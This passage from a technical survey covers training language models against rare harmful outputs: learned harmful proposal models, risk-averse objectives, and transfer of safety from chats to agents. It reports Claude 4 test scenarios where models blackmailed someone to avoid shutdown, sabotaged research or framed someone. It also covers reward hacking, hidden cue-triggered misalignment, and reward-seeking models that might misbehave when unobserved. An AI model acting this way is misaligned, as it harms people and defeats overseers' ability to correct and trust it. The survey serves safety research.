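$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second makes responses from the target less probable, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

A simpler target shows why the second term matters so much for rare failures. Suppose the target contained only harmful responses, in the proportions in which the policy produces them, so that $\tau=\pi_\theta h/p(x)$. Then

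$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\frac{1}{p(x)}\sum_y h(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\log p(x).$$

The added term therefore applies gradient descent to the logarithm of the elicitation probability, while ordinary training applies it to the probability itself. In the earlier one-parameter model, ordinary training on class A prompts takes 9 million units of $t$ to cut $p$ from one in a million to one in ten million. The next tenfold cut takes ten times as long. With perfect samples from the target and $\lambda=0.1$, the added term takes about 23 units for every tenfold cut.

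RePULSe changes the objective as well as improving the sampling. It deliberately gives rare failures more influence, whereas Frank and colleagues, like Ciosek and Whiteson, used importance weights to preserve the original objective. Zhao and colleagues show that if the policy were its own proposal, the expected update would be the same as subtracting an extra penalty from the reward of bad responses. A developer could write that penalty into the reward without a second model, but the policy would still hardly ever produce the responses it applies to.

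In limited tests, the target that contains only responses below a reward threshold did worse than the exponential target. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the exponential target helps because it moves the proposal towards lower rewards even before any sample counts as bad. A pass-or-fail grader, such as the one Reflection used for Beam, would give no intermediate scores to guide the proposal.

### Why the proposal should cover many failures

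A policy needs only one good way to answer a prompt, but if a proposal finds only one kind of failure, the others get no direct correction. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,g)$, which heavily penalizes it for missing anything the target contains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would minimize the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\tau)$. If the target is split equally between two failures and the proposal always writes the first, the reverse divergence is only 0.69, but $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,g)$ is infinite.

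The choice of divergence does not prevent collapse by itself, because the weighted samples come from the proposal. Zhao and colleagues found that when all the samples for a prompt were identical, one standard way of minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,g)$ made that response even more probable, which could start a feedback loop. They instead used a contrastive loss that gives no update in this case.

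Comparing the bad responses with one another, as GRPO compares rollouts, raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the policy quickly learned to produce them. Lowering the probability of every bad response in proportion to its weight avoids this.

### What the experiments found

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small early language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output was bad if it contained a word from a short list, mostly swear words. Two standard reinforcement learning methods quickly reduced the probability of a bad output and then made little further progress, as the one-parameter model predicts. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

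Two larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose by inspecting examples.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
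| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| Test samples per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs | 10 | 5 |

Both experimental settings included a KL penalty. As a result, the policy with the best average return (reward minus the penalty) still gives bad outputs some probability, and reducing that probability further must lower the return. Zhao and colleagues varied each method's settings and plotted the share of bad outputs against average return. They then drew a curve through the settings that no other setting of the same method beat on both measures.

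RePULSe samples from two models at each step, so each update takes about twice as much computation. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe got half as many policy updates, with two passes through the prompts instead of four. It still had the better curve in the larger setting, and in the smaller setting it did better where bad outputs were rarest. Its advantage grew when every method got the same number of updates. The other methods included a reward with an extra penalty for bad outputs and a version of RePULSe that used the policy as its own proposal, so the gain came at least partly from the learned proposal.

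RePULSe also appeared to resist GCG attacks better. Zhao and colleagues used GCG to search for a ten-token suffix for each of ten harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses fell below the threshold. Ten requests are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

The experiments provide less evidence about rare harm in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues did not report results for ordinary prompts separately, and their examples suggest that the proposal produced different faults on these prompts. It learned to comply with harmful requests, but it wrote confused or false statements when asked about the health benefits of drinking water. A general reward model gives low scores to both nonsense and harm, so a developer trying to reduce harm on ordinary prompts would need a reward that separates the two. The experiments also used far too few test samples to measure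 a one-in-a-million rate.

### What could go wrong at a larger scale

RePULSe could do well with half as many policy updates because the policies were close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe after two passes fell far behind the standard methods after four. It could still beat them when they also had only two passes. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to regain its advantage with enough training, but they lacked the computing power to check.

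A safer starting model makes the proposal harder to train because that model produces few bad responses to learn from. Longer responses also make training harder, since each importance weight is a product over more tokens. The proposal could start from a model without safety training, as long as it still wrote responses that the policy could plausibly produce.

The proposal is itself a harmful model, and a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or released it. Zhao and colleagues note that training a model on the negated reward would have a similar result, so the method gives attackers little that is new. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during evaluation. The danger is greatest for agents with access to real systems, because their failures can have effects before a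 grader sees them.

### Training on the worst fraction of outcomes

Other researchers train on the worst outcomes without a separate proposal. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) first train on full batches so that the model learns what good responses look like. They then gradually drop the highest-scoring rollouts until only the worst fraction of each batch remains.

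The method was tested on tasks such as continuing a film review positively. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's continuations had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning, although the results varied considerably over three runs. The method ranks rollouts from different prompts together, so it mostly selects those from difficult prompts. The reported scores also come from difficult prompts, not from the worst of many responses to the same prompt. The gains are therefore closer to those from oversampling hard prompts than to those from training against rare bad responses to ordinary prompts.

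Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR separately to each prompt, so an easy prompt's worst responses count too. They use the identity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. A small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level. The policy also takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can choose how cautious it should be after training.

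Among 70-million-parameter models tested for harmful responses, one trained on the worst 90% of outcomes had an average safety score of 5.57 over the worst 20%, where higher is better. One trained on the worst 10% scored 8.48, and the adjustable model scored 8.54 without having trained at the 20% level. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also reports that giving more weight to the worst outcomes made responses to unfamiliar prompts less harmful than limiting average harm did.

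These tails are still far too wide to isolate rare harm. Suppose again that safe responses score 1 and harmful ones 0, and ignore the KL penalty. If $p$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction contains every harmful response and is otherwise safe, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=1-\frac{p}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=10\%$, the objective penalizes harm ten times as heavily as the average reward does, but the policy produces no more harmful responses than before. Setting $\alpha$ to one in a million would focus training on class A's failures, but a developer sampling from the policy would discard 999,999 of every million rollouts. Zhao and colleagues also note this inefficiency. A learned proposal could supply samples for CVaR as well. When Zhao and colleagues measured CVaR over the worst 0.01% and 0.3% of outputs, RePULSe also did better than its alternatives.

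### Rewarding unsafe reasoning and a safe answer

A reasoning model can reach a harmful answer in two stages, first reasoning towards it and then giving it. If unsafe reasoning occurs once in 10,000 responses and leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, this produces one harmful answer per million responses. Making unsafe reasoning common would create many more cases in which the policy could go on to give a harmful answer, much as splitting methods reach a rare event through less rare ones.

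In June 2026, Kim and Kumar trained a model in roughly this way, though they aimed to reduce over-refusal and used only harmful prompts. They first tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests. The models rarely reasoned harmfully, but when they did, their answers also tended to be more harmful. In their method, SEAR, the reward for harmful reasoning stops rising once a moderation tool's score reaches 0.3.

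When Kim and Kumar added this reward to the one for a safe answer and applied the total to the whole response, the answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts. The answers to harmless prompts also became less helpful. When they trained only on rollouts whose answers were not yet fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually occur together. The final method applies each reward only to the part of the response it scores.

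The recovery test replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. On one set of harmful requests, the answers averaged 0.901 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.869 after training with a reward only for safe answers. On a second set, the scores were 0.815 and 0.769. The same moderation tool supplied the training reward and the test scores, so the difference might be smaller with a different grader.

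RePULSe keeps its harmful model separate from the policy, whereas SEAR's policy still reasons about harmful actions after training. That reasoning could cancel SEAR's benefit for rare failures. For example, if training raised the rate of unsafe reasoning from one response in 10,000 to one in two, the chance that such reasoning leads to a harmful answer would have to fall from 1% to two in a million to keep the overall rate of harmful answers the same. Kim and Kumar did not measure rates that low. The visible reasoning could also be harmful in itself.

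Other methods train the model to recover from unsafe reasoning without rewarding it for producing that reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that if only safe answers are rewarded, the reasoning behind them may still be unsafe. Its method starts half of the training responses with misleading reasoning, then rewards both safe reasoning and a safe answer. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning.

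*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to correct its own unsafe continuations, on the grounds that supervised fine-tuning against sampled bad responses changes only a few of the paths a response could take. The same concern applies to RePULSe, which can directly correct only the responses its proposal generates. Training a model to recover could cover more paths, if the model detects the problem before it produces the harmful content.

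### Combining the two kinds of search

RePULSe works with any set of prompts, so a developer can combine it with oversampling or adversarial prompts. The gain depends on how rarely the policy produces harmful responses. A proposal that wrote harmful responses half the time would produce 50 times as many as the policy does on class B prompts, and 500,000 times as many on class A prompts. For class B, ordinary rollouts are probably enough at first, and a second model may not be worth training. The proposal becomes more useful as training succeeds. Once class B's elicitation probability has fallen to one in 10,000, the same proposal would produce 5,000 times as many harmful responses as the policy.

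Searching for responses cannot replace searching for prompts when the harm depends on unusual input. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. Ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100 such prompts, but a million test prompts would probably include none. Sampling more responses to those million prompts would not reveal the problem.

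*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) searches in the opposite order, taking a harmful response from a dataset and generating prompts that could naturally lead to it. This resembles the ideal proposal over prompt-response pairs. However, its target is natural language restricted to harmful outputs, not the policy's own failures in deployment. It may therefore spend effort on responses the policy would almost never give and miss unusual ones that are not in the dataset.

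A shared unsafe proposal could reduce the compute needed to estimate the harm rate, and it could also help a developer choose between the two kinds of search. If a few ordinary prompts accounted for most of the estimated risk, the developer could add them and similar prompts to the training set. If the risk were spread across many prompts, it would be better to train against the proposal's responses.

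## Whether safety learned on selected prompts carries over to deployment

Oversampling, prompt generators and searches for bad responses all train a model on situations that a developer selected. These differ from the situations the model meets in deployment, and this distribution shift can undermine safety training in three ways.

Training may contain the same kinds of prompts as deployment, but in different proportions. Importance weights can correct this, but they remove much of the extra influence on training that oversampling gives the selected prompts.

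Users may also send types of prompts that training left out, such as tasks where the model controls a computer. For these prompts, $q(x)=0$, so there are no rollouts to weight. The model's behavior on them depends on what it learned elsewhere, including in pretraining.

Finally, good behavior may depend on a cue that marks the training prompts. Suppose every training prompt is a chat without tools. Policy A refuses harmful requests everywhere, while policy B refuses them only in such chats. Both earn the same average reward $R(x)$ on every training prompt, so for any weights $w(x)$

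$$\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,\big[R_A(x)-R_B(x)\big]=0.$$

No weighting of these prompts can favor A over B. Only a prompt on which the two policies behave differently can do that.

The last two failures can look alike, since a model trained on chats might misbehave with tools for either reason. A developer can tell them apart by changing only the cue, such as whether tools are attached. If the model handles a request well in a chat but badly with tools, the fix is to train on the same requests in both forms. If it handles the request badly in both, it needs training on new kinds of requests.

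Either failure can account for most of the harm that remains after training. In the running example, suppose a tenth of class B prompts reach the model with tools attached, and training on chats cuts the elicitation probability from 1% to 0.01% in chats but leaves it at 1% with tools. A test that uses only chats would show a hundredfold improvement. Class B's real contribution to the harm rate would fall only ninefold, from 1.0 to 0.11 per 100,000 responses, and 92% of the remaining harm would come from prompts with tools.

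### Training on near-copies of a test

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios where the models acted as agents with access to tools, they sometimes did something plainly wrong to reach their goal, such as blackmailing someone to prevent their own shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Harmlessness training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, other training might have encouraged it, or harmlessness training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The harmlessness training data consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat. Misbehavior fell when the team improved only the safety data, and it kept falling during later RL, which counts against the other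 two explanations. In one scenario, the model also misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behavior seems to have depended on the name.

The team first generated prompts of the missing kind, with scenarios much like the test ones, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior over three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning.

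| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, responses checked for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, better-reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats giving ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 transcripts of good behavior in a situation very similar to the test removed only a third of the misbehavior. To get better-reasoned responses, the team added instructions while generating them, such as to work openly within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The model was then more likely to discuss the ethics of its position. Previously, it had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave.

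In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma and the model has no tools. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives a careful answer. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, even though the chats look much less like the test. The model trained on the chats also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

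Training on near-copies of the test can also improve the test result without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on these scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but in the team's controlled experiments, training on near-copies also did not improve results on held-out audits.

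The responses mattered at least as much as the prompts. To produce the advice data, a model drafted each prompt, revised it, drafted a response and then rewrote that response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Misbehavior rose to 2% when the model didn't revise the prompts, a difference within the margin of error, and to 19% when it didn't rewrite the responses.

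This is a concern for a developer who relies on RL, where the policy writes its own responses. The weakest dataset in the table contained ordinary model responses that had passed a check, which is roughly what one round of RL with a pass-or-fail grader would reinforce. RL also makes bad responses less likely and repeats the process with new rollouts, so it might do better. Kutasov and colleagues report that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the rewards were appropriate.

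Getting appropriate rewards may be the harder part. When the team selected responses using scores from its RL preference model, the results were worse than with the simple check for good conduct. The team thinks the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behavior in these scenarios. So a grader, like a policy, can fail to transfer to a new kind of prompt.

### Adding tools that the model does not need

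Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of prompt variety directly by using RL to train a fine-tuned version of the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixtures of harmlessness prompts. The plain prompts covered many topics, but most were just a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. The varied prompts used the same user messages but added tool definitions and more complex system prompts, some of which tried to describe circumstances that would make it acceptable to help.

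The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, so even the varied prompts looked little like the test scenarios. Adding them to the training mix still made misbehavior on those scenarios fall noticeably faster during training. Policy B from the example above would explain this. A model that has learned to refuse only in plain chats complies with a harmful request when tools are attached, and training can then penalize that response.

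The size of the benefit is less clear. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they report the experiment. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the reduction may not be due to the tools alone.

The team got further improvements by changing what the model learned before RL. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The team then ran RL on harmlessness prompts, starting from several versions of a smaller model, and the versions already trained on such documents kept their advantage. A developer who cannot list every situation in advance can therefore change how the model behaves by default when a prompt is unlike anything in training.

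### From conversation to action

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model that gives good answers in a chat may act badly as an agent because the two settings differ in what the model receives, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes information. A chat prompt might tell the model that it will be retired tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would get a stream of office messages, emails and file listings, with the retirement mentioned in passing in one email. It would have to notice the retirement and its implications without being offered two labelled options.

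They direct this argument mainly at safety tests that describe a scenario and ask for a reply, but they also apply it to alignment training. They present the argument as preliminary and consider the question empirical.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides some evidence that safety training may not carry over to deployment. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out harmfully. For instance, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and the agent should work out that it must keep the important ones. All 19 models scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity without looking for more information. The four models that Plaut went on to train had all already had safety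 training from their developers.

Refusal training might not help here, because refusing is seldom the right response. For example, one ToolEmu task asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. A harmlessness mixture of harmful requests and benign look-alikes teaches a model when to refuse, but it may contain no examples of checking before acting.

Chat data can still improve agents if it teaches the right thing. Anthropic's advice chats did so under supervised training, and Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report a similar result for RL at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations designed to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, across twelve fields from health to engineering. The conversations involved conflicting interests or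 uncertain facts, so that neither a blanket refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would earn a high score.

These conversations replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture. The resulting model did better than one trained on the standard mixture with the same compute on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model was also less deceptive when using tools, although the added data did not train for good behavior during tool use.

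In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to overlap between the training and test subjects.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026, *Beneficial Trait RL*) ran an outside replication, building their own data and training the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. This gave about 51,000 rollouts, close to the number in the running example. The core results held up, but the effect was much weaker on two other models. They attribute this to the limited quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

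In both the Anthropic and the OpenAI experiments, the model had to weigh competing considerations in the chats that helped agents. These chats may carry over better than plain refusals because agents have to make the same sort of judgment. This is a guess, since neither team compared the two types of chat with everything else held equal.

### Why safe behavior may be harder to transfer than skill

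Safety learned on one agentic task can also fail to carry over to another. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that better training methods may not fully solve this, because the relationship between a task and the right way to do it safely is more complicated than the relationship between a task and the right way to do it when safety is ignored.

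They prove a version of this claim for a simple control problem. A task is a matrix $Q$ that sets the cost of each deviation in a system's state. The best controller for the task is another matrix, $K(Q)$, which turns the current state into an action. An agent that handles many tasks has to learn the mapping from $Q$ to $K(Q)$, and the Lipschitz constant measures how steep that mapping can get:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert}.$$

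In the safe version, the controller must also perform as well as possible under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Slutzky and colleagues show that, under certain technical conditions, the safe controller's constant can be arbitrarily larger than the ordinary controller's.

The larger the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(K)$, the more training tasks a developer needs for the same guarantee. Suppose the agent has learned the right controller for every training task, its mapping from tasks to controllers is no steeper than the true one, and a new task lies within a distance $\delta$ of some training task. Its error on the new task is then at most $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(K)\,\delta$. If the constant is ten times as large, the training tasks must be ten times as close together, which takes about a thousand times as many tasks if they vary along three dimensions.

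This is a worst-case argument, and the mapping might be steep only for tasks that nobody requests. So Slutzky and colleagues also ran experiments in which a learner imitated either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. They used three settings: the control problem itself, a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid dangerous regions or cope with disturbances, and a Llama 3.2 language model doing customer-management tasks. In all three, the learner imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble imitating the safe one on new tasks.

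The experiments measured how much the learner's actions differed from the teacher's, not how much harm they caused, and some differences from a safe teacher are harmless. The experiments also used imitation, whereas in RL a model tries its own actions and learns from the score. Still, the results give developers a reason to run rollouts on more kinds of task before running more attempts at the same tasks.

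### Bad behavior that appears only with a cue

Researchers can study a model's dependence on a cue most easily when they plant the cue themselves. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many unrelated ways. Its supervised fine-tuning experiments showed that diluting the bad examples with good ones, which had seemed to prevent this, can hide the problem instead.

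In one of them, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model never gave a misaligned answer in 100 attempts when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while the same remark about a road trip drew none.

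In a second experiment, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats and then asked general questions unrelated to programming. They asked the questions once in the usual way and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, usual format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
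| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Changing the share of insecure code in the training data had little effect compared with changing the format of the test questions. When that share fell from 90% to 20%, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in the Python format dropped by less than three percentage points. Even with 5% insecure code, models still showed some misalignment in that format. A developer who tested only with the usual questions would have judged nearly all of these models safe.

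Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 good chats did not reliably fix models that had been trained entirely on insecure code. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code data. The good chats included no such prompts, so they did little to correct the models' behavior in those cases.

Harmlessness training does not deliberately include bad examples, but a faulty grader can reinforce bad responses in one type of environment while the model behaves well in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking in production RL environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that one such model was still misaligned in some contexts after RL from human feedback.

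The strength of this effect in other settings is uncertain. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up the Anthropic study and published their code and some of their models. They found low misalignment rates on every test except one about framing a colleague, and the error bars were fairly wide. In experiments on inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that the bad behavior is acceptable, Dubiński and colleagues found that dependence on cues tended to be weaker when a model trained on its own responses, as it does in RL. The dependence did not disappear, however, and prompts similar in form to the training instruction could set off the bad behavior even if they meant the opposite.

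### Whether later training wears safety away

Most developers continue to train a model for usefulness alongside its safety training or after some of it. Earlier studies of chat models found that later training often weakened refusals, even when the new data was harmless. Plaut expected the same result in agents but did not find it.

The experiments trained four open-weight models with DPO on half of the ToolEmu tasks and tested them on the other half. Two language models scored each attempt for safety and, separately, for helpfulness, on scales from 0 to 3. Plaut always tested a model with the evaluator that had not supplied its training scores. If $S$ is the average safety score and the subscripts give the order of training, the share of the safety gain that persisted is

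$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}.$$

A model trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the gain in score that safety training alone gave over helpfulness training alone. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1 and safety training alone gave 2, the model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score 1.84.

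Part of this persistence may come from the method. DPO limits how far a model moves from a reference model, and in the second stage the reference was the safety-trained model. Plaut chose this setup because it is standard in earlier work. Plaut suggests that safety may also persist because safe and helpful behavior overlap in these tasks, so a safe agent may already be close to a good solution for helpfulness.

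The 84% figure measures how well safety survives later training, not whether it transfers to new kinds of prompt, because the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark. So it doesn't contradict the evidence that chat training left agents unsafe. The result resembles the one for insecure code, where later training on good chats left bad habits partly in place. In both cases, what the model learned earlier survived training that did not directly oppose it, which helps a developer whose early training was sound.

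However, Plaut's models did not learn to be both safe and helpful, even though the training data included outputs from models that did well on both, often by gathering information first and then offering the user clear options. Across all the training configurations, safety fell as helpfulness rose, along nearly a straight line ($R^2=0.77$). Training on both scores at once produced another point on that line.

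### When variety favors the wrong strategy

The evidence so far supports training on varied prompts, though there is an argument that variety can make one failure more likely, in which a model behaves well only to score well.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly, which may mean behaving exactly as its developers intend. For instance, it might consider cheating on a programming test, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. In harmlessness training, such a model would refuse a dangerous request because it expected a penalty for helping. On training prompts with an accurate grader, its answers would look the same as those of a model that refuses because of the danger. In deployment, it might comply once it concluded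 that nobody was scoring the answer, and models do sometimes recognize a test. Reward-seeking would thus be a very general case of behavior that depends on a cue.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than competing strategies and still overtake them if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

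A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* helps to show why. Reflection found that it could predict how behaviors spread during RL from two things: how common a behavior was after supervised fine-tuning, and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. In each batch, the log-weight of a behavior grows in proportion to its share of rollouts, $f$, times its average advantage. While the behavior is rare, its share therefore follows

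$$\frac{df}{dt}=c\,f^2,$$

where $c$ combines the learning rate and the advantage. Starting from a share of $f_0$, it takes a time of about $1/(c f_0)$ to become common.

Now divide the same training among $K$ environments. A habit that works in only one of them gets $1/K$ of the updates, so from a starting share of $h_0$ it needs about $K/(c h_0)$. A strategy that works everywhere gets all the updates, assuming that what the model learns in one environment transfers fully to the others. If both earn the same advantage, the general strategy becomes common first when

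$$K>\frac{h_0}{f_0}.$$

If local habits start at 1% of rollouts and reward-seeking at one in 100,000, reward-seeking overtakes them once training covers more than 1,000 environments. The condition for overtaking is a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

The same calculation applies to other habits that work across environments, such as considering who might get hurt. If that habit started at 1% of rollouts and earned rewards similar to those for reward-seeking, it would become common long before reward-seeking did. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results look like an example of this, since a small amount of varied training strengthened good behavior on many unrelated tests and reduced reward hacking.

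The danger arises when the grader scores a worse answer higher, because a model that reasons about the grader can then earn more reward than one that tries to do the right thing. A wider variety of prompts can make such errors more common, since a developer is less likely to have checked the grader in every setting. A grader like Anthropic's preference model, which judged agentic scenarios poorly, could cause this problem. A developer who adds new kinds of prompt should therefore check the grader on each kind before training.

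There is little direct evidence on reward-seeking, and it conflicts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions were more likely to choose the one they believed the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both studies compared earlier and later stages of training, so neither tests the prediction about variety. That would require training models on different numbers of environments with the same number of rollouts and equally accurate graders.

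Even if the prediction is right, it applies to RL training as a whole, and harmlessness prompts are usually a small part of that, such as the 5% in Beam's safety run. The coding, mathematics and tool-use tasks in the rest of a typical run probably have more influence on whether a general strategy such as reward-seeking is rewarded. A developer couldn't make those tasks less varied without making the model less capable. Keeping the safety prompts uniform would therefore do little to reduce the risk, and it would make it easier for the model to learn a rule like policy B's, which works only in the format those prompts share.

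## Measuring the harm rate in deployment

After a round of training, a developer usually knows the new model's attack success rate but wants to know its deployment harm rate. Both are averages of elicitation probabilities, but the attack success rate weights each prompt by its share of the test set, while the harm rate weights it by its share of real traffic. The attack success rate can therefore fall while the harm rate rises. This has happened at OpenAI, which keeps a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues report that the share of these prompts that drew disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.1 to 3.9% for GPT-5.2, while the rate in ChatGPT rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses. On extremist content, none of four successive models failed on the hard prompts, though the rate in use varied between 0.1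 and 4.6 per 100,000.

Choosing test prompts because an older model failed on them also exaggerates the newer model's improvement. Suppose a developer samples one rollout on each of many class B prompts and keeps the prompts that gave a harmful response. The old model's recorded failure rate on this set is 100%, but it would fail only 1% of the time if run again. A new model that was no safer would appear to have removed 99% of the failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a milder form of this problem. Its fixed jailbreak test uses attacks written to break earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse.

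Testing on the training prompts is even more misleading, because training makes those prompts less likely to elicit harmful behavior but may have much less effect on other prompts. For this reason, half of the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak test came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

### What a test with no failures shows

If the harm rate is $H$, the chance that $n$ independent responses include no harmful one is $(1-H)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $H$ gives

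$$H=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

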